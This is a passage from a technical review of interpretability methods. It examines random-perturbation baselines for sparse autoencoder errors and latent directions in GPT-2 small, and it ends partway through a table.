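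Σ also does not describe how activations at neighbouring tokens vary together. If an experiment replaces the activations at every position with noise drawn separately for each, the noise matches the covariance within positions but not between them.

### Estimating the covariance

The worst practical problem is that a few very large values can dominate the covariance matrix. Salfati found that after the fourth block of GPT-2 (block 3, counting from zero), two of 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance. Noise built from that covariance would have about 90% of its squared length in a two-dimensional plane. If the noise had a total length of 20, its component in the other 766 dimensions would have a length of only about 6.3. If the two dimensions share the variance equally, the participation ratio of Σ is about 2.5, so even a thousand random draws would be little more than pushes within the same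 plane. The formula with tr(FΣ)/tr(Σ) also becomes unreliable, because it assumes that the length of g varies little from draw to draw.

First tokens are a common reason that a few dimensions hold most of the variance. In many transformers, the activation at the first position of a sequence has a much larger norm than the rest, concentrated in a few coordinates. Suppose that in sequences of 128 tokens, the first activation is thirty times as far from the mean as a typical one. Its squared distance is 900 times as large, so one token in 128 contributes about 88% of the total variance. This may partly explain Salfati's two dimensions, since 32 sequences of 256 tokens include 32 first tokens.

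The simplest precaution is to leave the first position out of both the covariance and the experiment. Heimersheim and Mendel excluded it by using only the last of ten tokens. It also helps to report how much of the variance the largest components account for, and to repeat the comparison without them. If the result changes a lot, the original comparison mainly tested those few directions.

GPT-2's activations encode token position, so a covariance pooled over the whole context includes the variation between early and late tokens. If an experiment perturbs only the tenth token, noise drawn from that covariance partly pushes the activation towards values typical of other positions. Estimating the covariance from the same positions that the experiment perturbs removes this mismatch.

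Small samples are a problem mainly in larger models. With fewer activations than dimensions, Σ has zero variance in some directions, so the noise has no component in them. Sampling error still distorts the principal components in larger samples. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, 32,000 independent activations in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would produce estimated variances between about 0.71 and 1.33. In Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions, the range would be about 0.41 to 1.84. Activations from the same passage resemble one another, so the effective sample is smaller than the token count.

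Sampling error in the covariance does less harm than it might seem, because the errors largely cancel in the average effect. Along any direction chosen in advance, 32,000 independent Gaussian draws would determine the variance to within about 1%. The covariance should still come from different text than the test prompts, so that chance features of the prompts don't affect both the covariance and the test. Individual low-variance components need more caution, because their estimates are poor and their effect on the model is disproportionate to their variance. When Salfati projected GPT-2's activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto the top 256 principal components, which kept 99.9% of the variance, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) still rose from 47 to 145.

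Cholesky factorisation, the usual way to compute L, requires positive variance in every direction and can fail without it. Heimersheim and Mendel worked with activations whose entries average to zero, a common convention in interpretability software. Every such activation is orthogonal to the vector of all ones, so Σ has zero variance in that direction. Building L from the principal components avoids the problem and adds no noise in that direction.

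## Should the comparison direction point away from the original activation?

After matching the covariance, experimenters still have to choose how to turn the random vectors into directions. In July 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel used each random vector as a target t and pushed the base activation x towards it, in the direction t − x. The t term adds new content, while the −x term removes some of what the activation already contained. An SAE's decoder direction only adds something, and Lee and Heimersheim argued later that year that this difference made the comparison unfair.

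### The claim about real activations

The flaw affected one of the main results of the July report. Heimersheim and Mendel had compared two kinds of target: real activations from unrelated text, and Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance. In every example they showed, the KL divergence jumped at a shorter distance when the target was a real activation. The same happened when they rotated the activation instead of moving it in a straight line.

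They explained this with the same kind of threshold Mendel proposed in reply to Gurnee. A push towards another real activation changes perhaps a couple of hundred features by a lot, so it should cross a threshold sooner than an equally long push spread thinly over thousands. They conceded in a footnote that a push towards a real activation also dampens the features already active in the base, but left this out of their explanation.

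In a further experiment, Heimersheim and Mendel blended a real target with two Gaussian ones and mapped how far the activation had to rotate before the KL divergence passed 0.5. The unblended real target needed the smallest rotation. If that held in general, researchers might be able to find features by searching for the most sensitive directions, without training an SAE. They cautioned that the map covered only two random directions in a 768-dimensional space.

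### Five directions and their overlap with the base

Lee and Heimersheim compared five directions in order to separate the effect of the target from the effect of subtracting x. In the table, g is a Gaussian vector with the mean and covariance of real activations, and r is a real activation from another token. The last column applies when all these vectors have the same length and are uncorrelated with one another.

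| Direction | Vector before scaling to length one | Cosine with −x |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Random vector, every direction equally likely | About 0 |
| Covariance-matched difference | g − x | About 0.71 |
| Covariance-matched mixture | g₁ − g₂ | About 0 |
| Real difference | r − x | About 0.71 |
| Real mixture | r₁ − r₂ | About 0 |

The figure of 0.71 assumes that t and x are perpendicular and have the same length ℓ. Then t − x has length √2 ℓ and its dot product with −x is ℓ², so the cosine between them is ℓ²/(√2 ℓ · ℓ) = 1/√2, and half of the squared length of the push goes into removing x. If t and x instead have cosine similarity c, the cosine between t − x and −x is √((1 − c)/2), which is 0.54 for the average similarity of 0.42 that Giglemiani and colleagues measured. For the mixtures, the cosine with −x stays near zero in both cases because their two vectors are on average equally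 similar to x.

Removing part of x can be harmless by itself. When Gurnee shortened activations without turning them, the output hardly changed. But in a difference direction, the removal weakens the old content relative to the new, so the activation turns further than it would under a mixture push of the same length. For perpendicular vectors of equal length, a difference push that covers half the distance to the target turns the activation by 45°, while a mixture push of the same length turns it by 35°. At the full distance, the angles are 90° and 55°.

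### Why rotation may not remove the problem

A norm-preserving perturbation compares directions at the same angle, but whether this fixes the problem depends on the mean of the activations. The following argument comes from the rotation formula, not from a reported experiment.

Write the base as x = μ + a and the target as t = μ + b, where μ is the mean of all activations. The vector a is the base's own deviation, the part that distinguishes it from an average activation. Assume that μ, a and b are perpendicular and that a and b have the same length. The cosine similarity between x and t is then

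k = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖a‖²)

The rotation formula first discards whatever part of t − x runs along x. This leaves

(1 − k)μ + b − ka

If the mean is zero, k is zero and only b remains, so the rotation has removed the confound. Rotating the activation still subtracts (1 − cos θ)x from it, but this loss is the same whichever direction it is rotated toward, including mixtures, so the comparison is fair.

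If the mean is large, k is close to 1 and the remaining vector is almost b − a, the original difference direction, whose cosine with −a is close to 0.71. (For any k, the cosine is k/√(1 + k).) The rotation preserves the mean, which all activations share, but still removes what is specific to the original activation. A mixture direction, b₁ − b₂, contains no a, however large the mean is.

The amounts can be large. At an angle θ, a rotation along the difference direction removes this fraction of a:

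(1 − cos θ) + k sin θ / √(1 − k²)

With k = 0.9, a 10° rotation removes 37% of the base's own deviation, while a mixture at the same angle removes 1.5%. Heimersheim and Mendel note that their activations do not average to zero. Their rotation experiments therefore don't rule out the confound.

These cosines describe shares of length, which can differ from shares of effect. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) tested this by setting one coordinate of a layer to zero at a time and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. The few coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the model's behaviour. So although a difference direction removes a lot of the base, only an experiment can show whether the removal affects the model's behaviour.

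### What happened when the base was left out

Lee and Heimersheim ran that experiment at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, where real activations are 81.59 apart on average. Their longest perturbations had length 101, so those along a difference direction typically overshot the target activation by about a quarter. At that point the original deviation has reversed sign.

On average, difference directions changed the output more than mixtures did, whether the vectors were real or Gaussian. Real differences also changed it more than Gaussian differences, which reproduces the July result. But real activations had almost no advantage over Gaussian vectors in the mixtures, which don't contain minus the base.

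This is hard to reconcile with the explanation in terms of features. The difference between two unrelated real activations also mostly changes a couple of hundred features, so under that explanation it should reach thresholds sooner than a Gaussian mixture. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note to the original report saying that he was less confident in the result and that the baseline effects he found with Lee might largely explain it.

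In the forum post that preceded the paper, Daniel Lee (2024) also checked layer 2, which is closer to where Heimersheim and Mendel had perturbed. Difference directions again produced a higher KL divergence than mixtures. When he instead measured L2 distance at layer 11, the gap was clear for perturbations at layer 6 but minimal for those at layer 2. Perhaps removing the base's content mostly alters the parts of the late activation that the predictions depend on, in which case L2 distance would dilute the effect.

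This only partly undermines the July claim. For short pushes, equal covariance guarantees a near-tie between the mixtures whether or not the model has features, so only the longer pushes test the threshold explanation. The July claim was also about where individual curves rise, and an average over two million tokens can hide differences in where they rise.

Real and Gaussian difference directions both contain −x, so subtracting the original activation can't by itself explain why the real ones have a larger effect. The subtraction must combine with some property of the target. One possibility is that a real difference ends at an activation the model could have produced, with its own confident predictions, while a Gaussian difference or a mixture of either kind ends at an artificial one. Real activations might then be special as endpoints even if the directions built from them are ordinary.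 Lee and Heimersheim's experiment doesn't test this.

A result from the following month partly conflicts with this. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) used the gradient of GPT-2's loss to measure how steeply the loss changes at the very start of a push. From layer 3 on, the slopes were significantly larger along differences between real activations than along isotropic or covariance-matched directions.

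This result seems to conflict with the near-tie between the mixtures. If the pair of activations is unrelated to the base, the average squared slope depends only on the covariance, so real differences should have no advantage by that measure. Olmo and colleagues averaged absolute slopes, which also depend on the shape of the distribution, but rare large values would lower that average. A more likely explanation is that the pairs were related to the base. They don't specify whether the base could be one of the two activations, and activations from the same passage would share content with it. Until someone repeats the measurement with unrelated pairs, the result is weak evidence against the near-tie.

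### Ablating and doubling a latent

For short pushes, the quadratic formula for KL divergence partly explains why removing what is already there matters so much. Averaged over targets, the effect of a difference direction is about halfway between the effect of covariance-matched noise and that of an equally long push along a, if a has a typical length. Difference directions therefore do more than mixtures only if the model is more sensitive to changes in its current content than to changes in the content of other texts. This is plausible, since the content of a sentence about France should matter more to its continuation than absent features of computer code.

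The quadratic formula predicts exactly the same effect for pushes along −a and +a, so it can explain why the model's own content is sensitive, but not why removing that content should be worse than adding more of it.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), a collection of informal notes by the company's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey reported evidence that the sign matters. He trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each latent, he multiplied its value by 0 (ablation) or by 2 (doubling) on tokens where it was active, and measured the average increase in the model's loss.

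If the latent has value f and its decoder direction w has length one, ablation adds −fw to the activation and doubling adds +fw. The two perturbations have the same length and lie on the same line, so neither covariance nor distance can explain a difference between their effects. Lee and Heimersheim recount that ablation nevertheless had a much greater effect than doubling. They thought this seemed related to their own finding, because a difference direction partly ablates everything that distinguishes the base activation.

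A threshold would produce this asymmetry. Suppose a feature's current value is 8 and a later layer's output depends on whether that value exceeds 5. Setting the feature to 0 changes the output, while raising it to 16 does not. Daniel adds in a footnote that perturbations containing minus the base generally had stronger and qualitatively different effects.

The connection remains a conjecture. Lindsey changed single latents in a very small model, and Anthropic asked readers to treat the notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. A direct test would move the same base activation equal distances along −a and +a. The five published directions don't include this test, so comparing them can't distinguish sensitivity to the model's own content from a special sensitivity to losing that content.

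### What a mixture direction contains

Lee and Heimersheim recommended mixtures because they remain meaningful if features are linear. On that hypothesis, an activation is approximately a constant plus a sum of feature directions,

x ≈ c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i and dᵢ its direction. Subtracting one activation from another cancels the constant:

x₁ − x₂ ≈ [f₁(x₁) − f₁(x₂)]d₁ + [f₂(x₁) − f₂(x₂)]d₂ + …

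What remains is a sum of feature directions, which makes a mixture a more natural comparison for SAE directions and errors than isotropic noise.

The weakness is that about half of the features have negative coefficients, those that are stronger in x₂ than in x₁. In a difference direction, the negative features are active in the base, so subtracting them turns them down. In a mixture, they come from an unrelated text and are mostly inactive in the base. If each token had 100 of 20,000 equally common features active, two unrelated activations would share an average of 0.5 features. The mixture therefore pushes nearly every negative feature below zero, which presumably never happens on real text.

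A mixture's squared length divides about equally between positive and negative features. If later layers ignore values below zero, the negative half has no effect, so a mixture of length 20 would act like a push of about 14 along positive features alone. Mixtures would then be too mild a baseline for any perturbation that mostly adds features.

Daniel suggested that negative features might also be why real and Gaussian mixtures differ so little. Features that are zero or positive have a lopsided distribution, which a Gaussian can't reproduce. But the difference of two real activations has a symmetric distribution, because x₁ − x₂ is as likely as x₂ − x₁. The mixture therefore loses one of the properties that distinguish real activations from Gaussian noise.

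A single real activation minus the mean, r − μ, would avoid most of this. It has the same covariance after scaling, contains no −x term, and keeps its active features positive. Only the average activation is subtracted, and it is spread thinly over many features. Lee and Heimersheim did not include this direction among their five.

Later work has continued to use differences between unrelated activations, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call their randomly paired controls their most stringent baseline. The negative features in these differences are appropriate when testing contrastive directions, which are also differences and remove one concept while adding another. SAE errors don't have this built-in symmetry, since an SAE can omit features of the base activation as well as add absent ones.

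## Do SAE errors still look pathological under the better baselines?

Lee and Heimersheim reran Gurnee's experiment with mixtures and conclude in their abstract that SAE errors are no longer pathologically high. They are more cautious in the body of the paper because the result varied by layer.

### The rerun, layer by layer

They kept Gurnee's model, SAEs and amount of text. They tried replacing each activation with its SAE reconstruction and with points at the same distance from the activation in three other directions: isotropic, covariance-matched mixture and real mixture.

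Gurnee's gap reappeared. At every layer, the isotropic points had a much smaller average KL divergence than the mixtures and the reconstructions. The covariance-matched mixtures had a slightly lower average than the real mixtures at every layer. The reconstructions' average was higher than that of the covariance-matched mixtures at some layers and lower at others. Lee and Heimersheim plot these averages but don't state ratios, and they call the variation across layers considerable.

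At layer 6 they also tried SAEs from another group, Dan Braun and colleagues. Across a range of L0 values, the reconstructions had nearly the same average KL divergence as covariance-matched mixtures. Sparser SAEs usually leave longer errors, and the mixtures always had the same length as the error, so this similarity probably holds over a range of error lengths.

By this comparison, the errors at layer 6 are not pathological on average. Gurnee's finding still holds, but with a smaller effect, at the layers where reconstructions did more damage than mixtures. This qualification tends to be left out. For example, Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark write in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the effect "disappears" when the baseline is the difference between two random activations, which is a stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim's findings support.

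Daniel listed three possible reasons for the variation: the baseline, the SAEs, or something peculiar to certain layers. The Gaussian and real mixtures had nearly the same effects at every layer, which is evidence against one possible problem with the baseline, that extreme first-token activations dominate the covariance matrix. If they did, nearly all the Gaussian mixtures would point along the same few directions. A real mixture would do so only if one of its two activations came from a first token, which happens in about one pair in 64 when sequences are 128 tokens long. Two such different sets of directions would be unlikely to have such similar effects.

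The variation between layers more likely comes from the SAEs. Bloom's SAEs differ from layer to layer in both sparsity and quality, and at layer 6, the errors of sparser SAEs did more damage at equal length. Testing SAEs with several L0 values at every layer, as Lee and Heimersheim did at layer 6, would show how much of the variation comes from sparsity.

### Pushing further along the error

Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction tests the error at only one length, so Lee and Heimersheim also moved layer 6 activations along the error direction, by distances well beyond the average distance between two real activations.

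For ordinary SAEs, the KL divergence stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly, close to the curve for covariance-matched mixtures. The flat start is not necessarily a plateau, since Daniel found that the L2 distance at layer 11 grew in proportion to the perturbation's length from the start, which fits KL divergence growing quadratically for small perturbations.

That sparser SAEs had more harmful errors agrees with Gurnee's hypothesis that SAEs do damage by dropping whole features.

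End-to-end SAEs gave a very different curve. Braun and colleagues train these to preserve the model's output instead of the activation, by minimising the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. An SAE trained this way could produce the right output through different computations in the later layers, so they trained a second version to also keep the later activations close to the originals. Both versions' reconstructions tend to lie further from the original activation than an ordinary SAE's, but change the output less.

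The KL divergence along the errors of both versions stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. The low values are expected, because the training rewards preserving the output at the reconstruction. It doesn't penalise damage to the output beyond that point, which may explain the sharp rise, although Lee and Heimersheim don't test this.

They also report that the effect of L0 reverses between short and long pushes for end-to-end SAEs. The direction of the reversal isn't clear, because they describe lower L0 as more harmful in both ranges. For the plain end-to-end version, the reversal vanished when Daniel measured L2 distance at layer 11, so he suspected that training on KL divergence caused it.

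End-to-end errors don't look pathological over the first 50 units of length, where they do even less damage than mixtures. This doesn't make the dictionary better, because an error can be long but harmless for more than one reason. Daniel thought the plain version might use directions outside the space activations normally occupy, where the model hardly responds. That would be the opposite of what researchers want from a dictionary of features.

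An SAE's error can also score below the baseline because the SAE leaves out something large that the model doesn't use. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an example from Braun and colleagues. At one site, the direction with the highest variance had no effect on the model's behaviour except at the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents on it, while an end-to-end SAE used two. Leaving out such a direction makes the error long without affecting the model's behaviour, so a score below the baseline doesn't indicate a problem in this case.

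### Single latents against mixtures

Lindsey had reported in Anthropic's April 2024 notes that perturbations along SAE latent directions changed a model's output more than random perturbations did, which suggested that SAEs had found directions the model uses. But the random perturbations were isotropic, so the comparison had the same weakness as Gurnee's.

Lee and Heimersheim repeated the experiment at layer 6 with covariance-matched mixtures as a baseline. For each token, they picked a random latent that was not dead but was inactive throughout the passage, and perturbed the activation along that latent's decoder direction. All the SAEs they tested beat isotropic noise. Some were above the mixture baseline and others below it, depending on the kind of SAE and its L0.

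Lower L0 was associated with a larger effect for all three kinds of SAE. Perhaps a sparser SAE has to use more important directions. Daniel's more mundane explanation is that the directions of sparser SAEs may align better with the principal components that carry most of the variance. In that case, the test again mostly detects variance, and beating the mixture baseline does not show that a latent is a feature of the model.

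He then compared one SAE of each kind, with L0 between 27.5 and 31.4, at lengths of 20, 40 and 61. The plain end-to-end SAE had the weakest latents. The ordinary SAE's latents were stronger than those of the second end-to-end version for short pushes, but the difference shrank for longer ones. Lee and Heimersheim had expected the end-to-end SAEs to do best, because their training selects for effects on the output. They attribute the plain version's result to its directions being more evenly spread over the space, which makes them behave more like isotropic noise. They also warn that equal L0 may not be a fair match, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0.

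### What an equal average can hide

Lee and Heimersheim list their reliance on averages as a limitation, and it matters a lot for SAE errors. Gurnee's test with 500 isotropic draws per token, also at layer 6, found many reconstructions that did no more damage than the noise and many that did far more. Mixtures do much more damage than isotropic noise on average. If this holds on most tokens, the less damaging reconstructions must be milder than mixtures, and the others must be worse than mixtures for the averages to be equal. SAE errors would then still be pathological, but only on some tokens. Alternatively, mixtures may be mild on exactly the tokens where the reconstruction does little damage. Repeating the 500-draw test with mixtures would show which explanation is right, but Lee and Heimersheim did not do this.

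The tie also depends on the mixtures' covariance, which matches that of the activations but may not match that of the errors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in the models it tested, SAEs reconstruct the largest principal component almost exactly, with less than 0.3% of the total squared error lying along it. If that component accounts for a fraction w of the variance, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained fraction. For example, if w = 0.9, an SAE that leaves 2% of the total variance unexplained leaves about 20% of the remaining variance unexplained.

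Those measurements suggest one way the mixtures could be too harsh, though they don't test mixtures directly. Suppose the largest component holds half the variance and the model is three times as sensitive along it as along everything else. A mixture puts half its squared length there, so its average effect is (3 + 1)/2 = 2 in units of the sensitivity elsewhere. An SAE error puts almost nothing there, so its effect would be about 1 if its direction were otherwise ordinary. An SAE error that had the same effect as the mixtures would then be twice as damaging as expected. If the model were less sensitive along the largest component than elsewhere, the mixtures would be too mild instead.

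Another mismatch probably flatters the mixtures. Lee and Heimersheim left minus the base activation out of them on the grounds that SAE errors do not necessarily involve the base. To some extent they do. If a reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the original activation and the length that brings it closest, its error has a cosine of about 0.44 with minus the base. That is closer to the figure for difference directions than to the near-zero figure for mixtures. Since difference directions do more damage than mixtures, a baseline with the same overlap as the errors would presumably do somewhat more damage too, and the errors would look milder beside it. (The argument is weaker if the overlap lies mostly along the mean that all activations share, because removing that may be harmless.)

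The known mismatches therefore bias the comparison in different directions, by unknown amounts. The near-tie at layer 6 is good evidence against a gap as large as the one Gurnee measured, but much weaker evidence that there is no gap.

### Structure in the error

An SAE's error is a fixed function of the activation, so it can be very different from a mixture even if it does exactly as much damage.

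Engels and colleagues measured how simple that function is. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map from the activation to the error vector on 150,000 activations from ordinary text, then tested it on about 97,000 others. The share of variance the map predicted (R²), averaged over the error's coordinates, was between 15% and 72% depending on the SAE. Wider and less sparse SAEs had less predictable errors.

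They describe this as about half of the error vector. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that an average R² over coordinates is not a share of the total error. If one coordinate has variance 99 and an R² of 0.1, and another has variance 1 and an R² of 0.9, the average R² is 0.5, but the map predicts only about 11% of the total variance.

The size of the error was easier to predict. A linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error. Small and large SAEs also reconstructed the same tokens poorly, so the poor reconstructions are not due to chance in one training run. Gurnee had found a similar pattern across the layers of GPT-2 small.

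A linear map's ability to predict SAE error doesn't seem to come only from predicting that the reconstruction is too short. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions in Gemma 2 were about 10% shorter than the originals. If the map were predicting only this shrinkage, the predicted part of the error would point almost exactly opposite the activation, but its cosine with that direction was only around 0.5. This also supports the point about overlap, in a newer model and with newer SAEs.

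In their explanation, the activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense remainder that no short list of directions can capture. An SAE learns the most common features and gets their values or directions slightly wrong. Its error therefore combines the features it never learned, the dense remainder, and the mistakes it introduced. A linear map can recover much of the unlearned features and the remainder if they lie in directions that the learned features don't occupy. It can't recover much of the introduced mistakes, because the encoder that produces them is nonlinear.

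To check this, they used SAE reconstructions as artificial activations, so that they knew every component, and added known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense remainder correlated 0.98 with the noise added to the input, and their estimate of introduced mistakes correlated 0.90 with the noise added to the output. The method worked less well when they replaced the reconstructions with sums of random vectors, which is a reason for some caution about real activations.

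*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the decomposition on Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs had smaller and less linearly predictable errors than general-purpose SAEs. One would expect this if much of the predictable error consists of features that a general dictionary had no room for, although a narrow domain may also be easier.

The predictable part of the SAE error was at most slightly more harmful for its size than the remainder. Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction separately, at layer 20 of the same model. Each reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slightly larger effect from the predictable part. They compared the two parts with each other, not with noise, so the whole error could still be more harmful than a fair baseline.

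The structure of an SAE's error matters even when the error does no extra damage. Suppose an SAE always drops information about a token's position in the text. This error might do no more harm per token than a mixture of the same length, but a researcher who explains the model through the SAE's latents will always miss position. Averaging over more text would cancel out independent noise, but it won't recover the missing position information.

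For this reason, researchers who trace a computation through such dictionaries keep the error as a separate "error node". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a case where deleting these nodes badly disrupted the traced circuit. In another study of an 18-layer model, 39% of the weighted influence from input to output ran through error nodes. That study used a variant of the SAE that predicts the output of feed-forward layers, so the percentage does not apply to SAEs themselves, but such errors evidently contain information that the model uses.

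### Newer SAEs and larger models

Nobody appears to have published the mixture comparison for reconstruction errors on a larger model or a newer kind of SAE, so the conclusion is based on GPT-2 small. The closest work is Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), which used randomly paired differences as a control in six larger models and tested SAE latent directions in one of them, but did not test reconstruction errors.

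Other recent work with random baselines randomises the dictionary rather than the error. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The constrained versions scored almost as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly higher on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). On synthetic data with known features, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. An SAE could therefore pass the mixture test even if its dictionary is wrong.

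It's hard to guess how the test would come out on current SAEs. Engels and colleagues note that the newer designs they studied are less prone to shrinkage, which should remove some of the error that the SAE itself introduces. Wider SAEs also have errors that are less predictable from the activation and probably contain fewer common features that the SAE left out. Both changes alter what the error contains, and the result in GPT-2 small varied between layers even among SAEs of a single design.

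## How are synthetic activations built from SAE latents, and how sensitive is the model to them?

The mixture test examines only an SAE's errors. Giglemiani and colleagues tested the SAE's description of an activation as a sum of latents. If that description is complete, an activation is just a "bag of latents", defined by which latents it contains and how strong they are. A synthetic activation built from latents with the right statistics should then affect the model like a real one.

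Standard SAE training already assumes something like this. Minimising the squared error plus the penalty λ(a₁ + a₂ + …) on latent values is equivalent to finding the most probable latents when their joint probability is proportional to

exp(−λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)) = exp(−λa₁) · exp(−λa₂) · …

The probability is a product with one factor per latent, which means the latents are assumed to be independent. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives such implicit assumptions for several SAE designs. For the standard design, the assumption is that all latents are independent draws from a single distribution. Training finds the dictionary that works best under this assumption, but the latents in that dictionary may still depend on one another.

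### Three ways to fill the bag

Giglemiani and colleagues used Bloom's SAE for layer 1 of GPT-2 small. Activations that this SAE reconstructs well have about 21 active latents on average. The strongest latent accounts for about 49% of the total latent activation and the second for about 10%, with the rest spread fairly evenly over the others. The active latents also tend to point in related directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29 between pairs and 0.18 between the strongest latent and the others, although the most common value in both cases is close to zero.

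All three constructions start by encoding the base activation to get its active latents and their values. They then assign those values to different latents and decode the result. A synthetic activation therefore has as many active latents as the base, with the same values.

The simplest construction assigns each activation value to a latent drawn at random from the dictionary, but this selects unusually rare latents. With 21 of 24,576 latents active at a time, the average latent fires on about one token in 1,200. The latents in a real activation are mostly more common than that, because a latent that fires often is more likely to be active on any given token.

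The frequency-matched construction corrects this. For each active latent in the base, it draws one of the ten latents that fire about as often and gives it the original latent's value.

The structured construction is built around the strongest latent:

1. Call the strongest latent in the base s. List the 100 latents closest to s in firing frequency, leaving out dead ones.
2. From this list, choose the latent s′ whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity with s closest to 0.42, and give it the value of s.
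3. For every other active latent in the base, compute its cosine similarity with s. Find a latent that has the same cosine similarity with s′, and give it the original latent's value.
4. Decode.

Step 2 makes the strongest latents of the base and the target about as similar as two real activations are on average (a cosine similarity of 0.42).

The structured construction controls firing frequency only for the strongest latent, so it isn't just a stricter version of the frequency-matched one. It also doesn't account for how the weaker latents relate to one another, and Giglemiani and colleagues concede that its cosine similarities don't closely match those in real activations.

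A possible objection is that each synthetic activation copies its latent values from the activation it is later compared with, but they report that taking the values from a different real activation did not change the results.

### Pushing real activations towards synthetic ones

For the sensitivity test, they took 1,000 real activations, each from the last token of a ten-token prompt, and pushed them towards targets of each type in 100 steps of length 0.5. They measured the L2 distance after the final layer. They call its sudden rise the blowup and locate it at the step where the curve is steepest.

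Two types of target were compared using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance. For each type, a curve shows the share of runs that have reached their blowup by each step, and the KS distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. It is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if every run of one type reaches its blowup before any run of the other.

| Target | Mean step of blowup | Standard deviation | KS distance from real targets |
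|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 10.4 | 0 |
| Structured latents | 43.5 | 12.8 | 0.11 |
| Frequency-matched latents | 49.6 | 13.3 | 0.28 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 10.3 | 0.39 |
| Gaussian vector | 52.5 | 10.2 | 0.45 |

The paper calls the covariance-matched Gaussian vectors "random", so they are easy to confuse with the random latents. The Gaussian vectors' KS distance of 0.45 means that at some step, the share of runs past their blowup was 45 percentage points higher for real targets than for Gaussian ones. The row for random latents comes from a rerun that gave slightly different figures for the other targets.

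Synthetic targets behave more like real activations when their construction uses more of the statistics of real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that relationships between latents matter and that a bag of latents is a poor approximation of an activation. Even the structured targets differ detectably from real ones. If two sets of 1,000 independent runs had the same distribution, their KS distance would exceed 0.06 only about 5% of the time.

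They also write that real targets cause more localised blowups than Gaussian ones. The standard deviations in the table, 10.4 and 10.2, don't support this, but the claim holds when they measure the steps differently.

### How much of the advantage is distance?

The targets are at different distances from the base, so a push of length 20 covers half the path to a target 40 away but only 43% of the path to one 46 away. If the blowup tends to occur at a certain fraction of the path, it will occur at a later step for more distant targets, regardless of what they are made of.

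Giglemiani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each path divided into 100 equal steps from base to target. The last column below is an estimate of the distance from base to target, calculated by dividing the average length of the push at the blowup by the average fraction of the path covered at that point. For real and Gaussian targets, it agrees with the distance of about 40 reported in the paper.

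| Target | Mean position of blowup (% of path) | KS distance from real targets | Approximate distance of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 51.7 | 0 | 40 |
| Structured latents, without the 0.42 condition | 54.5 | 0.17 | 46 |
| Random latents | 55.3 | 0.19 | 46 |
| Structured latents | 55.7 | 0.22 | 39 |
| Frequency-matched latents | 57.1 | 0.27 | 44 |
| Gaussian vector | 64.9 | 0.62 | 40 |

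The clear ranking no longer holds. Purely random latents do about as well as structured ones, since a difference of 0.03 is within sampling error for about a thousand runs per type. According to the text of the paper's appendix, the two more careful constructions outperform random latents on this measure, but the appendix's table shows the reverse.

The condition that sets the strongest latent at a cosine similarity of 0.42 accounts for most of the change. Without it, the structured targets' KS distance rises from 0.11 to 0.31 when steps have equal length, but falls from 0.22 to 0.17 when steps are fractions of the path. The condition seems mainly to bring the target closer. Two vectors of length ℓ with cosine similarity c are ℓ√(2(1 − c)) apart, so raising c from 0.2 to 0.42 shortens the distance by 15%. The estimated distance also falls by about 15%, from 46 to 39.

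It isn't obvious which scale is fairer, because at an equal fraction of the path the push towards a distant target is longer. But every direction in this test runs from the base to the target and so contains minus the base, which Lee and Heimersheim showed increases the effect. With steps of equal length, a nearby target removes the base faster. With fractional steps, the perturbed activation is

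(1 − f) · base + f · target

so at each fraction f every target has removed the same share of the base, and any difference must come from what the target adds. That makes fractions the better scale for comparing the contents of the targets.

Using fractions of the path equalises this confound but doesn't remove it. Giglemiani and colleagues suggest that the model treats the target's contribution as noise until about 30% of the path, and the base's as noise after about 70%. On that account, a blowup near the middle mostly marks where too little of the base remains, and the target's contents shift that point by only a few percent.

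Mixing two synthetic activations would leave out the base activation. The gap between SAE-built and Gaussian targets might then shrink, as the gap between real and Gaussian targets did in Lee and Heimersheim's averages.

A more direct way to control for distance would be to build many bags of each type and keep only those that lie about 40 from the base, as real targets do. One could then compare structured and random latents at the same length and the same fraction of the path.

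### Other ways to locate the blowup

The steepest slope can be misleading when a curve is jagged, so Giglemiani and colleagues also tried two other measures.

To locate the blowup, one draws a straight line from the start of the curve to each later point and divides the area under the line by the area under the curve up to that point. The blowup is where this ratio is largest, which happens when the curve has stayed low for a long time and then risen. With steps of equal length, the results were similar to before (0.09 for structured targets, 0.25 for frequency-matched ones and 0.43 for Gaussian ones). With fractional steps, structured and frequency-matched targets were nearly equal, at 0.21 and 0.22, and Gaussian targets were at 0.59.

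The other measure finds the end of the gentle initial stretch, defined as the first step at which the slope differs from its initial value by more than 10%. It changes the order of the targets:

| Target | Mean step where the curve bends | KS distance, equal steps | KS distance, fractional steps |
|---|---|---|---|
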